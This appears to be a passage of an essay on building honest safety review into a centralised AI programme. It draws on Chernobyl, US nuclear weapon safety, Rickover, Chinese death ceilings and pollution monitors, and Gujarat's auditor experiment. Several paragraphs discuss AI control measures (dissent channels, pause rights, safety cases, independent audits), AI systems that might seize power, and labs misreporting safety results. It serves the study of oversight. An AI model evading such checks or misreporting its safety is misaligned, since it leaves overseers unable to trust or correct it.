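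The control rods had a separate fault. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. A length of graphite hung under each absorber and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, which made the rod more effective. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so 1.25 metres of water remained below it. In an emergency shutdown, the descending graphite pushed this water out first. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before the absorber arrived, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

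The danger depended on how much absorber the operators had left in the core, which they counted in rods. Research after the accident gave these results:

| Absorber left in the core | First seconds of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | The reaction slows strongly |
| About 15 rods, the permitted minimum | The reaction slows weakly for six seconds |
| About 7 rods | The reaction speeds up for eight seconds |

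An early design draft from 1965 had 68 emergency rods and absorbers long enough to cover the whole core. The production version had only 21 or 24 emergency rods and shorter absorbers.

### The warnings before Chernobyl

On 30 November 1975 the first RBMK reactor, at Leningrad, had an accident that released radioactivity. The official explanation was a badly made fuel tube. The ministry in charge of both the reactor's design and making nuclear weapons set up a commission, whose resolution of May 1976 shows that its members suspected the design. The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster emergency system. Engineers enriched the fuel and added automatic controls to make the reactor steadier, but did not build the faster system. Nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants the real cause of the accident.

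In late 1983, physicists starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the control-rod effect directly. The Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed the reaction up, and that a closer study would probably reveal other dangers. The physicists proposed better rods and a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer told the other plants that he would impose such a limit, but never did. The limit he described was also too loose, because it would have let operators go down to three to five rods when their rules required 15. A reviewer with the power to demand an answer might have caught both failures.

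The designers and the scientific supervisor knew that an emergency shutdown could be dangerous, and the plants had at least received a notice. The operators at Chernobyl thought the 15-rod minimum was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not know that going below it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

The regulator was badly placed to press the matter because until 1984 it was a division of the same ministry that designed the reactor. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get the regulator's permission for each. The designers of Unit 4 listed none, and the regulator approved their safety report in 1975. The Soviet commission later found that the design violated at least nine articles of the nuclear safety rules. Because the designers had not declared these violations, nobody had worked out how to compensate for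 them.

In *Producing Power* (2015), the historian Sonja Schmid describes how the Soviet state divided the work between a secretive weapons ministry, which had most of the reactor expertise, and an ordinary power ministry, which had to run most of the civilian plants, often with people trained in conventional power stations. The IAEA likewise blames poor communication between the organisations that operated the plants. It also reports a widespread belief that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never occur.

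On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 ran an overdue safety test to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps after an electricity failure. The unit had entered service in December 1983 without passing this test. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and the operators withdrew almost all the control rods to raise it again. They went ahead with the test at less than a third of the planned power. When they inserted the rods to shut the reactor down, its power surged and destroyed it. The IAEA thinks the rods probably made the decisive difference, though nobody can be certain, and it still considers the operators' decisions very poor.

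Less than a month and a half later, the authorities announced the main remedies, which were to add absorbers to the core, raise the minimum from 15 rods to 30, and keep nearly all rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers had proposed much of this years earlier, so the delay did not come from a lack of ideas. But the Soviet commission doesn't describe anyone being punished for raising the fault, so the case is better evidence about secrecy and a regulator's conflict of interest than about fear.

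Outside review also failed at first. When Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl operators at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, the IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and did not look for another. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Western nuclear professionals repeated the main points of the Soviet account while assuring the public that such an accident could not happen at home. But the Soviet delegation had also handed over data, and some Western analysts found that steam alone could not easily explain such a large power surge. They looked for another cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The outsiders had needed about a year, though they got the data only after the reactor had exploded.

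### American weapons that might go off by accident

Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the circuits that arm them. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and went through much of its arming sequence. It failed to explode because one switch was still set to "safe", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified records.

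In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Defense Department official, required that a nuclear weapon's chance of detonating prematurely be no more than one in a billion over its life in normal conditions, and one in a million in any single accident. Nobody could confirm the second figure from experience. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of an explosion, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 32 caused one. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* correctly calls the nuclear safety record perfect, but that record is compatible with a risk per accident tens of thousands of times the standard.

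Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see what happened. Fire could char a circuit board until its insulation conducted electricity, giving current an unplanned route to the detonators. PBS's *The Accident Report* recounts that Robert Peurifoy, who became director of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, and William Stevens, the first head of its nuclear safety department, were shocked at how vulnerable the weapons were.

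Their remedy used three components in a protected part of the weapon. Two "strong links" kept the arming circuit open. One closed only after the crew entered a specific code, and the other only after motion that matched the weapon's intended flight. A "weak link" failed early in a fire and left the circuit dead before heat could damage the strong links. Sandia had the concept by 1972, and the first bomb to use it entered the stockpile in 1977. Another improvement was an explosive much less likely to go off in a fire or crash and scatter plutonium. It had only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so warheads that used it had to be heavier.

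Older weapons remained in service without this protection. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter arguing that the government should retire or refit seven kinds of air-delivered weapon. In a history of Sandia's safety work, Stevens describes the response from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission as "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff mounted burned and crushed components on a board and showed it to thousands of people over the next 15 years. Some defence officials were furious because they took the briefing as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

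Apart from pride, the officials preferred to spend money on new weapons rather than on refitting old ones, which they expected to be replaced anyway. Classification kept most of the people who might have overruled them from learning of the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May 1990 that all the weapons were now safe. The directors of the three weapons laboratories gave testimony that undercut their claim. The National Security Archive credits Senator John Glenn, the laboratory directors and the Washington Post with opening the subject to public discussion. By the end of that year, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had permanently banned loading one type of short-range missile onto alert bombers in peacetime.

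Congress also asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, for an independent review. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), quotes an earlier task group's finding that officials knew of technical remedies in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. Drell's panel objected that the chairman of the existing safety committees always came from the military service that would use the weapon, and that most members usually reported to that service. It proposed "red teams" to look for faults in other people's work, with direct access to the secretaries of defence and energy. In any dispute, the designers would have to show that a weapon was safe, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

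The panel's effect is hard to separate from that of the end of the Cold War, which let the government retire many old weapons for other reasons. The panel also did not prevail on the new Trident II missile, whose W88 warheads used the more sensitive explosive and sat close to a rocket stage that could itself detonate. It had asked whether the country should redesign the missile, but the government kept the W88 and its explosive.

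| | RBMK reactors | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers propose a remedy | 1976 | By 1973 |
| Refitting of existing equipment begins in earnest | 1986 | 1984 |
| What brought change | A disaster | Official reviews, then Congress and the press |

The American delay was at least as long as the Soviet one, so democracy did not make a secret programme quick to correct its mistakes. But Peurifoy kept his job and went on arguing until 1990, when people outside the programme could hear him. The Americans were lucky, since another accident like Goldsboro during the delay might have ended differently. Stevens later wrote a history of the affair at a low level of classification so that weapons specialists could read it widely, but the Department of Energy raised the classification to secret.

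### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval reactor programme is the best evidence that one powerful person can make a secret programme safe. He ran it from the late 1940s until 1982, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The US Navy says that its nuclear ships have since travelled more than 170 million miles without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including on the submarines K-19 in 1961 and K-27 in 1968.

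Rickover controlled the technical rules, the training and the choice of people, and interviewed every officer who applied to join. He preferred simple, conservative designs with large margins for error. Before the *Nautilus* existed, his engineers built a full-size version of its reactor inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert, and in 1953 they ran it long enough to have crossed the Atlantic. The designers of the Soviet Moon rocket, by contrast, never test-fired its complete first stage on the ground.

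Rickover was rude to subordinates, but he made it hard for them to hide problems. The captains of nuclear ships and his representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst on the *Nautilus* during a dockside test. Investigators found that the shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe and could not say where else it had done so. Rickover had all the suspect piping replaced, although this delayed the most publicised ship in the navy. When the sodium-cooled reactor on the second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, developed leaks, he abandoned the design and replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one.

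One would want the same decisions from a ruler who fears his AI systems. Rickover accepted delay, paid for tests and treated an unexplained fault as a reason to stop. He was also an engineer who could follow the argument, whereas Beria had to ask how he could know that a reactor was running. A less capable admiral with the same authority could have done a great deal of harm, which is consistent with Sah and Stiglitz's finding that centralised systems vary more with the person in charge.

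Rickover was less of a lone commander than he seemed, and he faced restraints that a ruler above the law does not. He held posts in both the navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose outside advisers on reactor safety reviewed his designs. Navy promotion boards twice passed him over, and he stayed in the navy because Congress took his side. His superiors could also remove him, as they did in 1982. Three years later, the navy secretary censured him for accepting gifts from a shipbuilder. When he left, an executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, set his successor's authority and an eight-year term.

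A safe reactor also did not guarantee a safe submarine. The *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failure let in seawater. Investigators think the reactor shut down and the crew could not restart it in time to drive the submarine to the surface. Rickover's programme afterwards made the restart procedure faster. The earlier procedure had protected the reactor, but it was written with too little attention to a crew's urgent need for power.

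His engineers also had constant small warnings, such as leaking valves and failed pumps, that people could inspect, and a reactor does not behave differently when an inspector is aboard. An AI programme could copy his rules on training, prototypes and direct reporting, but the faults in its systems may be much harder to notice.

### Criticism between weapons laboratories

The NNSA, an agency within the US Energy Department, runs the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of American weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore. During the Cold War they held formal competitions, each with its own branch of Sandia, and nuclear tests showed whether a design worked. After testing stopped in 1992, each laboratory's judgement of the other's work became much more important. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) examined how well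 the laboratories had reviewed each other's work.

The National Academies judged peer review to be robust both within and between the laboratories. But Tabirian (2016), in *Committee*, reported that there was too little design competition to maintain design and production skills. The study recommended a series of competitions in which teams would take a new design through to a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. A reviewer who has never designed anything may check calculations well but miss a bad idea.

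One government owns both laboratories and keeps their work secret, yet their scientists seem to criticise one another seriously, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to organise criticism from above. Stalin's successors had a similar arrangement after they founded a second weapons laboratory. The American study warrants some caution, because the NNSA sponsored it to examine its own laboratories, and because an expert panel's approval of a review process doesn't show how many faults the process misses.

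Since 1992 these reviewers have also been in a position rather like that of alignment researchers, because they have to judge a device that nobody is allowed to test fully. But they can compare their models with more than 1,000 past American nuclear tests, while nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that had a real chance to seize power.

Reviewers must also be able to report flaws that embarrass their employer. A scientist at Los Alamos or Livermore who finds a flaw in the other laboratory's warhead helps his own laboratory and does not harm the president. But if a ruler has announced that his AI is safe, a scientist who finds a flaw in a rival laboratory's AI also contradicts the ruler.

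### Safeguards for a single AI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to organise criticism inside a single American AI project. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. The cases above allow a rough test of her main proposals.

Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Anyone who disagreed about a risk could use a dissent channel based on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case, and the complainant can appeal. A complainant could stay anonymous by speaking through a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the panel to settle the dispute, whereas many government channels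 only pass the complaint upwards. The rod measurements of 1983 and Fowler's letter of 1974 support her view, because both reached people with authority, who could then put off a decision. Anonymity would help less in a small team, where everyone may know who ran the test.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately. Extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally the board. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. A short pause would not have fixed the RBMK or the old bombs, whose faults needed years of refitting. It could matter more in AI, where she thinks a dangerous ability might appear during training. She acknowledges that an insider could misuse the power for sabotage, which is one reason longer pauses would need approval.

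The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They would do this before training a large model, after its initial training, before using it internally and before giving it wider access. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Such a board would have changed a great deal at Chernobyl, where the regulator that approved the reactor's design was then part of the ministry responsible for the reactor. It would also put the burden of proof on the project, as Drell's panel wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause.

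Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules and look for weaknesses in its safety methods. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint but have no part in deciding whether to accept it. An auditor who compared the RBMK drawings with the Soviet rules could have found the violations in the 1970s, as the Soviet commission did later. Separate risk estimates would have been useful in America, where the officials who had to pay for new safety features also judged how urgently the old weapons needed them. The estimates would be much less reliable for AI, because forecasters disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe.

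*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* relies on Congress, inspectors general and whistleblower protection laws, and leaves the danger of concentrated power outside its scope. A ruler who can abolish all three might still keep some of the paper's safeguards for his own reasons.

| Safeguard | Why a ruler might keep it | When he would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent channel | It reveals what managers hide from him | When the complaint is about his own plan |
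| Right to pause training | A short halt is cheap and may save his life | When a long halt threatens his deadline |
| Binding board | It makes his project look responsible | At its first refusal on something he badly wants |
| Separate risk estimates | He can read them in private | When they become known and embarrass him |
| Audit | It catches disobedient subordinates | When it reaches his own decisions |

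The board loses the most, because its value lies in its power to refuse the ruler. The audit and the private risk estimates would probably last longest. Stalin's officials audited research institutes energetically, and Beria wanted as many independent sources on his physicists as he could get. These safeguards would help an honest ruler find out whether his scientists are deceiving him, but they give little protection against a ruler who deceives himself.

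A ruler could make some commitments that are harder to take back. Once he publishes a safety method, he can't stop foreign scientists from testing it and publishing what they find. He could also let foreign inspectors examine his systems. He could expel them later, but everyone would see him do it. Both steps may help rivals improve their own systems, so a ruler who fears being overtaken may refuse. He could still publish the methods and test results while keeping the models secret. For instance, the Soviet authorities would have given away very little by publishing the dimensions of a control rod.

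## Statistical studies and field experiments on targets and reviewers

Archives seldom contain evidence of a successful deception, but economists can sometimes detect one in published figures. They compare officials' reports with measurements by machines or outsiders, or look for results too convenient to be likely by chance. Most of this work is about accidents and pollution, and none of it is about AI. But it covers hundreds of officials, factories and scientists at a time, and it includes an experiment in which a lottery decided which factories got independent reviewers.

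### Deaths just under the ceiling

In February 2004 China's State Administration of Work Safety gave every province a set of "death ceilings", limits on how many people could die in accidents that year. Coal mines, railways, roads, fires and several other categories each had a ceiling, and so did the total. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* printed the figures alongside the ceilings. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could be denied promotion. Raymond Fisman, one of the two economists who studied the programme, gives an example in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association. A provincial leader with a ceiling of 1,300 would face no penalty for 1,300 deaths but probably wouldn't be promoted after 1,301.

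Fisman and Wang (2017) collected most of the figures for *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* by hand from the newspaper. Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8 per cent a year. The original order had asked for 2.5 per cent in the first year, so the reported figures made the programme look very successful.

Fisman and Wang then divided each province's deaths by its ceiling, so a result above 1 means that the province failed. They used a discontinuity test, which estimates how common results are just below 1 and just above it, and compares the two. If nobody is adjusting the figures, the two estimates should be roughly equal, because accidents are partly a matter of luck. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths makes its roads and mines just safe enough to expect that number. The actual number would often be 30 or 40 higher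 or lower, and the province would break its ceiling in about half of all years. To cut that risk to about 2 per cent, it would have to be safe enough to expect only about 1,230 deaths. Across many provinces, honest results would therefore become less common gradually around the ceiling.

The reported figures instead drop sharply at 1. Fisman and Wang found this break in every category, and for total deaths, a break that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. They also checked the same provinces at the end of September, when an unadjusted count should be around three quarters of the ceiling, and found no clear break at that level except in coal mining. The pile-up just under the ceiling appeared in the last three months of the year, when officials knew how many more deaths the ceiling allowed.

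Officials could keep some deaths out of the count without concealing them. *Southern Weekly*, a Chinese newspaper, reported in 2007 that a badly injured road victim counted towards the ceiling only if he died within seven days, and that the authorities classified a death on the eighth day as natural. An official close to his limit in December had a reason to keep victims alive for a week, and a few may have recovered because of it. The definition of a workplace death was also open to argument. In October 2007 the safety administration had to issue a note explaining that a death at an unlicensed firm was still a workplace death, but the note had no legal force. The breaks were smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, as one would expect if officials were moving deaths between categories, because these deaths are harder to reclassify or conceal.

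The figures were probably too low even before anyone adjusted them in December. Fisman and Wang calculate that China's official workplace death rate in 2005 was 1.8 per 100,000 people, almost the same as the American rate. But Fisman says in the interview that a Chinese worker was more than ten times as likely as an American to be killed at work.

None of this proves that the whole 45 per cent was false, and Fisman and Wang do not claim that it was. A province could have made its mines much safer and then fudged the last dozen deaths. It could also have taken real safety measures in the final quarter, such as closing a dangerous mine for December, although it is hard to see how that would stop the count so neatly at the ceiling. Fisman and Wang had no reliable figures for industrial output or safety spending, which might have settled the question.

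Their data also begin in 2005, after the ceilings came in. Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, used a database of about 13,000 accidents from July 2000 to the end of 2005 to compare provinces exposed to the new incentive with a comparison group, before and after 2004. In the yearly estimates, reported deaths outside road traffic fell by about 40 per cent relative to the comparison group, while road deaths showed no clear change. An accident with three deaths counted as severe, so officials had a reason to report two instead. If many had, reports of two deaths should have become more common relative to the comparison group, and they did not. This is mild evidence that this kind of misreporting didn't produce the fall. But the effect on total deaths almost vanishes when Liu uses monthly figures, and the database consists of official reports, so the fall may reflect fewer deaths or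 fewer reports.

Some provinces passed the pressure down through rules known as "no safety, no promotion", which made local officials' careers depend on local ceilings. Fisman and Wang estimate that a province was about 10 percentage points less likely to break a ceiling after adopting such rules, compared with a failure rate of 19 per cent without them. The estimate is statistically weak. Among provinces that met their ceilings, results were nearly the same with or without the rules, so the rules seem mostly to have helped provinces that would otherwise have missed their ceilings to meet them. Fisman and Wang suggest that sharing the incentive may have made it easier for officials at different levels to agree on the numbers. A ruler who makes everyone in a laboratory answerable for the same safety score should expect something similar, because a junior researcher who might have contradicted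 the director would now also be penalised for a bad score.

These ceilings show the ratchet effect. When a province reported 10 per cent fewer deaths, its next ceiling was typically 5 or 6 per cent lower. Economists expect officials to game such a system, in this case by inventing deaths in a good year to keep the next year's limit loose. Fisman and Wang compared the figures for one large group of industries with figures from before 2004 and found no sign of this. Officials apparently cared more about promotion that year than about the next year's target.

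They also raise the possibility that the central government didn't mind. If it mainly wanted to reduce public anger, a steady fall in reported deaths would be enough, whatever was happening in the mines. A ruler who is afraid of his own AI systems differs because a published decline in failures doesn't make him any safer. But he may also want to calm the public and impress rivals, and the same report could go to all of them. China kept the ceilings after 2012 but stopped publishing the figures, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test on new data.

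### Taking the reading away from local officials

Chinese cities also used to report their own air quality, and the government counted their "blue-sky days", when pollution stayed below a set level. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) tested whether the frequency of daily readings from 2001 to 2010 changed abruptly at that level. For PM10 (particles less than a hundredth of a millimetre across), it did in about half of the cities. Suspicious reports were most common on days when they would be hardest to notice.

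A break at the cut-off shows that somebody was adjusting the figures close to it, but not how wrong the figures were on other days. A city that understated its pollution by the same proportion every day might show no break at all. The best check is to have someone else take the readings, which the central government eventually did by installing automatic monitors.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after new monitoring equipment was installed at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed at the higher level. Because the installation dates differed between cities, the weather or a factory closure is unlikely to explain a rise that followed installation from city to city. If the new readings are right, the old figures had left out about a quarter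 of the pollution, since a city with a true level of 135 had been reporting 100.

According to the AEA's summary of the study, reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33 of them, which leaves a good many with little or no change. New equipment that simply read higher than the old could explain part of the rise, but it should have raised readings by a similar amount in every city. Different cities had probably been understating their pollution to different degrees, and some may have been reporting it honestly all along.

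People had also been acting on the old figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which predict purchases well, rose after automation. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that residents had been protecting themselves too little because they believed their cities' figures, or at least had no better information. False reports about an AI system would do harm in the same way, since operators who think a system is safe give it more access and watch it less closely.

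On the day new monitors began reporting China's air pollution accurately, the recorded level rose by a third. An official in Beijing who looked only at the graph would have thought the air had suddenly worsened. If he had judged city governments by it, he would have punished those whose earlier figures were furthest from the truth, which may be fair, but he might also have concluded that the new monitors were a mistake. The first independent tests of a commanded laboratory's AI systems would probably cause a similar shock. The ruler would have to decide beforehand how to treat bad results, because once they arrive, the people responsible for the earlier results will say the new test is faulty.

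Automating the pollution monitors made their readings more trustworthy but did not end the gaming. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the change using satellite estimates of fine dust for small areas across China from 2008 to 2017, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). After automation, pollution close to the monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away. Yang and colleagues conclude that local governments concentrated their efforts around the monitors.

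The readings were now accurate, and part of the improvement in them was real, but the air near a monitor had become a poorer guide to the air in the rest of the city. This is an example of the multitask problem. The 3.2 per cent difference is small compared with the 35 per cent that the monitors uncovered, and the government was surely better off with them. But researchers could detect the difference only because satellite data also covered places without monitors.

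### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The High Court, which set up the scheme, let each factory choose and pay its auditor, but foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and recertification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

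Auditors and factory managers said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about 200 to 300 dollars. An honest audit of a textile factory, with three visits and proper laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, partly because the regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly read them.

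Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they persuaded the regulator to try something else. The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put about half of them under a new system for two years, and the rest carried on as before. The new system differed in four ways:

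- A lottery, instead of the factory, chose the auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

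The engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors, to check how inaccurate the old reports had been. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers measured the same chimneys and found 59 per cent over the limit.

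Some factories polluted much less than reported. An auditor who writes down a figure slightly under the limit saves the cost of measuring, and the figure attracts no attention however much the factory pollutes. The regulator could therefore no longer identify its best factories or its worst. A ruler whose laboratories all report an acceptable score would have the same trouble finding the method that works.

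Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The table combines the results for all pollutants from the last round of audits. The first two rows follow from Duflo and colleagues' estimates, and the last row is the second divided by the first.

| | Factory chooses and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors report as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
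| Readings within the limit when engineers measure | 56% | 62% |
| Chance that a report of "within the limit" is true | 66% | 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was really under, so the true chances may be lower. Even so, the difference is large. Under the old system, a clean report raised the chance that a reading was really within the limit only from 56 to 66 per cent, despite certificates, rotation and the threat of expulsion. The new system made reports informative enough to be useful, but some were still false, and auditors still reported suspiciously many dust readings just under the limit.

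In the second year, 15 audit firms worked for factories under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when they worked under the new one. This rules out better training or the selection of honest auditors as the explanation. It supports defining an independent reviewer by pay and career rather than character or qualifications, since nothing else about these firms changed from factory to factory.

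It is harder to tell how much each of the four changes mattered, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more business, even with some re-checks. If nobody re-checked, a randomly assigned auditor could take the higher fee and invent the figures, or take a bribe. There is some separate evidence for paying by accuracy, because the pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the lottery did not decide when the bonus began, so something else could in principle have changed at the same time.

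The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average). Most of the clear improvement was in waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they give good reasons to believe those readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The largest cuts were at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

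Accurate audits changed behaviour because an authority was ready to act on them, which an authoritarian state could surely do too. The reform was also cheap. It added about 420 dollars per factory per year to the average audit fee, plus the cost of the re-checks. Yet in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no government that had made a comparable change to how auditors are paid, even after the financial crisis had shown that credit rating agencies will favour the companies that pay them. Cost therefore can't be the main obstacle. A more likely one is that companies usually like choosing their own auditors.

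This is the most direct test of reviewer independence, and the results strongly favoured it. But the experiment did not test what auditors do when the person who assigns them, pays them and has them re-checked hopes for a particular answer. In Gujarat, the factories could not punish the auditors, and the regulator, who could, wanted accurate reports. A ruler who orders safety research is partly in the regulator's position, because he wants to know what his laboratories are hiding, and partly in the factory owner's, because he has a plan of his own and would like to hear that it complies.

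### Russia's share of the world's papers

Targets for science raise a further difficulty because a figure can rise without anyone falsifying anything. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree that set a goal for Russia to produce 2.44 per cent of the world's papers in journals indexed by Web of Science, a commercial database, by 2015. Its share at the time was roughly 2 per cent. The government also gave extra money to selected universities and expected them to climb the international rankings. Many universities began paying their staff bonuses for papers in indexed journals.

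Russian output in the main databases grew quickly, but it is unclear how much of the growth was new research, because the databases were changing too. In a hypothetical example, a database lists 2 million papers in a year, of which 40,000, or 2 per cent, are Russian. It then adds previously excluded journals containing 10,000 Russian papers and 10,000 from elsewhere. The Russian share rises to 50,000 out of 2.02 million, or almost 2.5 per cent, which meets the decree's target without any additional research. The real databases also added journals. At the end of 2015 Web of Science launched a new index for journals that had not qualified for its older ones, and Scopus, its main competitor, had also been adding Russian journals.

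In *Trends in Russian Research Output Indexed in Scopus and Web of Science*, Moed, Markusova and Akoev (2018) broke down the counts of Russian papers by document type, language and journal. They concluded that the counts depend strongly on the database and on changes in its coverage, and advised caution in judging Russian science by them. Much of the growth was also in conference proceedings, which are usually quicker and easier to get into than good journals. Russian papers were still cited less than the world average for their fields, but that comparison also depends on coverage, since adding little-read journals to a database lowers a country's average even if its scientists' work hasn't changed.

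Around the beginning of 2020, after an investigation by a commission of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Russian journals agreed to retract more than 800 papers, many of them for plagiarism or for publishing the same text twice. The decree can't be blamed for this, because most of the papers were in Russian-language journals, many of them outside the databases it counted. The retractions do show that scientists in a country with a strong central government could expose bad work when the fault was easy to demonstrate. The commission could demonstrate copying by comparing texts, but it would have had more difficulty showing that an original paper was pointless.

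An alignment programme with a publication target would face the same temptations, as would one that counted completed evaluations or new safety methods. Every result counted might be genuine, but a researcher who needs six papers by December will look first for small, low-risk results, which are always available.

### Scientists with time to fail

A funder can also choose not to set a target. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, picks biologists and supports them for five years at a time, with no fixed project. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists whose support it ends get about two more years of money while they look for other funding. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, usually pays for a particular project over a shorter period. Applicants must describe in advance what they will do, and the money stops if a renewal fails.

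In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on ordinary grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the first in its prior record, then examined how each group's work changed afterwards.

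The Hughes scientists published about 39 per cent more papers than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent. They also moved further from their earlier subjects. They had more failures too, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. A manager who judged them by their average paper, or by how rarely they failed, might have thought the money badly spent.

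This wasn't an experiment, and the Hughes institute chooses its people carefully. Its committees may have spotted scientists who were about to do remarkable work, using signs that don't appear in past records. The appointment also brings prestige and generous funding, so the institute's patience may not be the only cause. And these were some of the best biologists in America, who could be trusted to work hard without a deadline. Giving five free years to everybody in a large state programme might have a much smaller effect.

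Still, of these studies, it is the closest to basic research on alignment, and it fits the multitask model's case for flat pay. Both groups of scientists lived comfortably. A biologist who lost a grant had a bad year but could apply again or move to another university. If such a mild difference in how funders treat failure goes with a large difference in what scientists attempt, the prospect of disgrace or prison would presumably make them even more cautious, though nobody has measured that.

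A ruler could in principle copy the Hughes system, because it needs no parliament or free press, but his scientists would have to believe that he wouldn't ask for results in the second year.

### When nobody knows what to measure

A central authority can order independent measurement even if it isn't democratic. The Chinese government put automatic monitors in its own cities and discovered much that local officials had kept from it. Much of today's AI safety testing could be checked in the same way. If a laboratory reports that its model refuses dangerous requests 99 per cent of the time, outside testers with access to the model can repeat the test for a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

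In the earlier example of a frightened laboratory, reviewers as effective as the reform in Gujarat would expose about 80 per cent of the concealed failures. That would raise the chance that a reported pass is real from 0.55 to about 0.74, out of a possible 0.82. Such reviewers could therefore undo most of the damage from lying at low cost.

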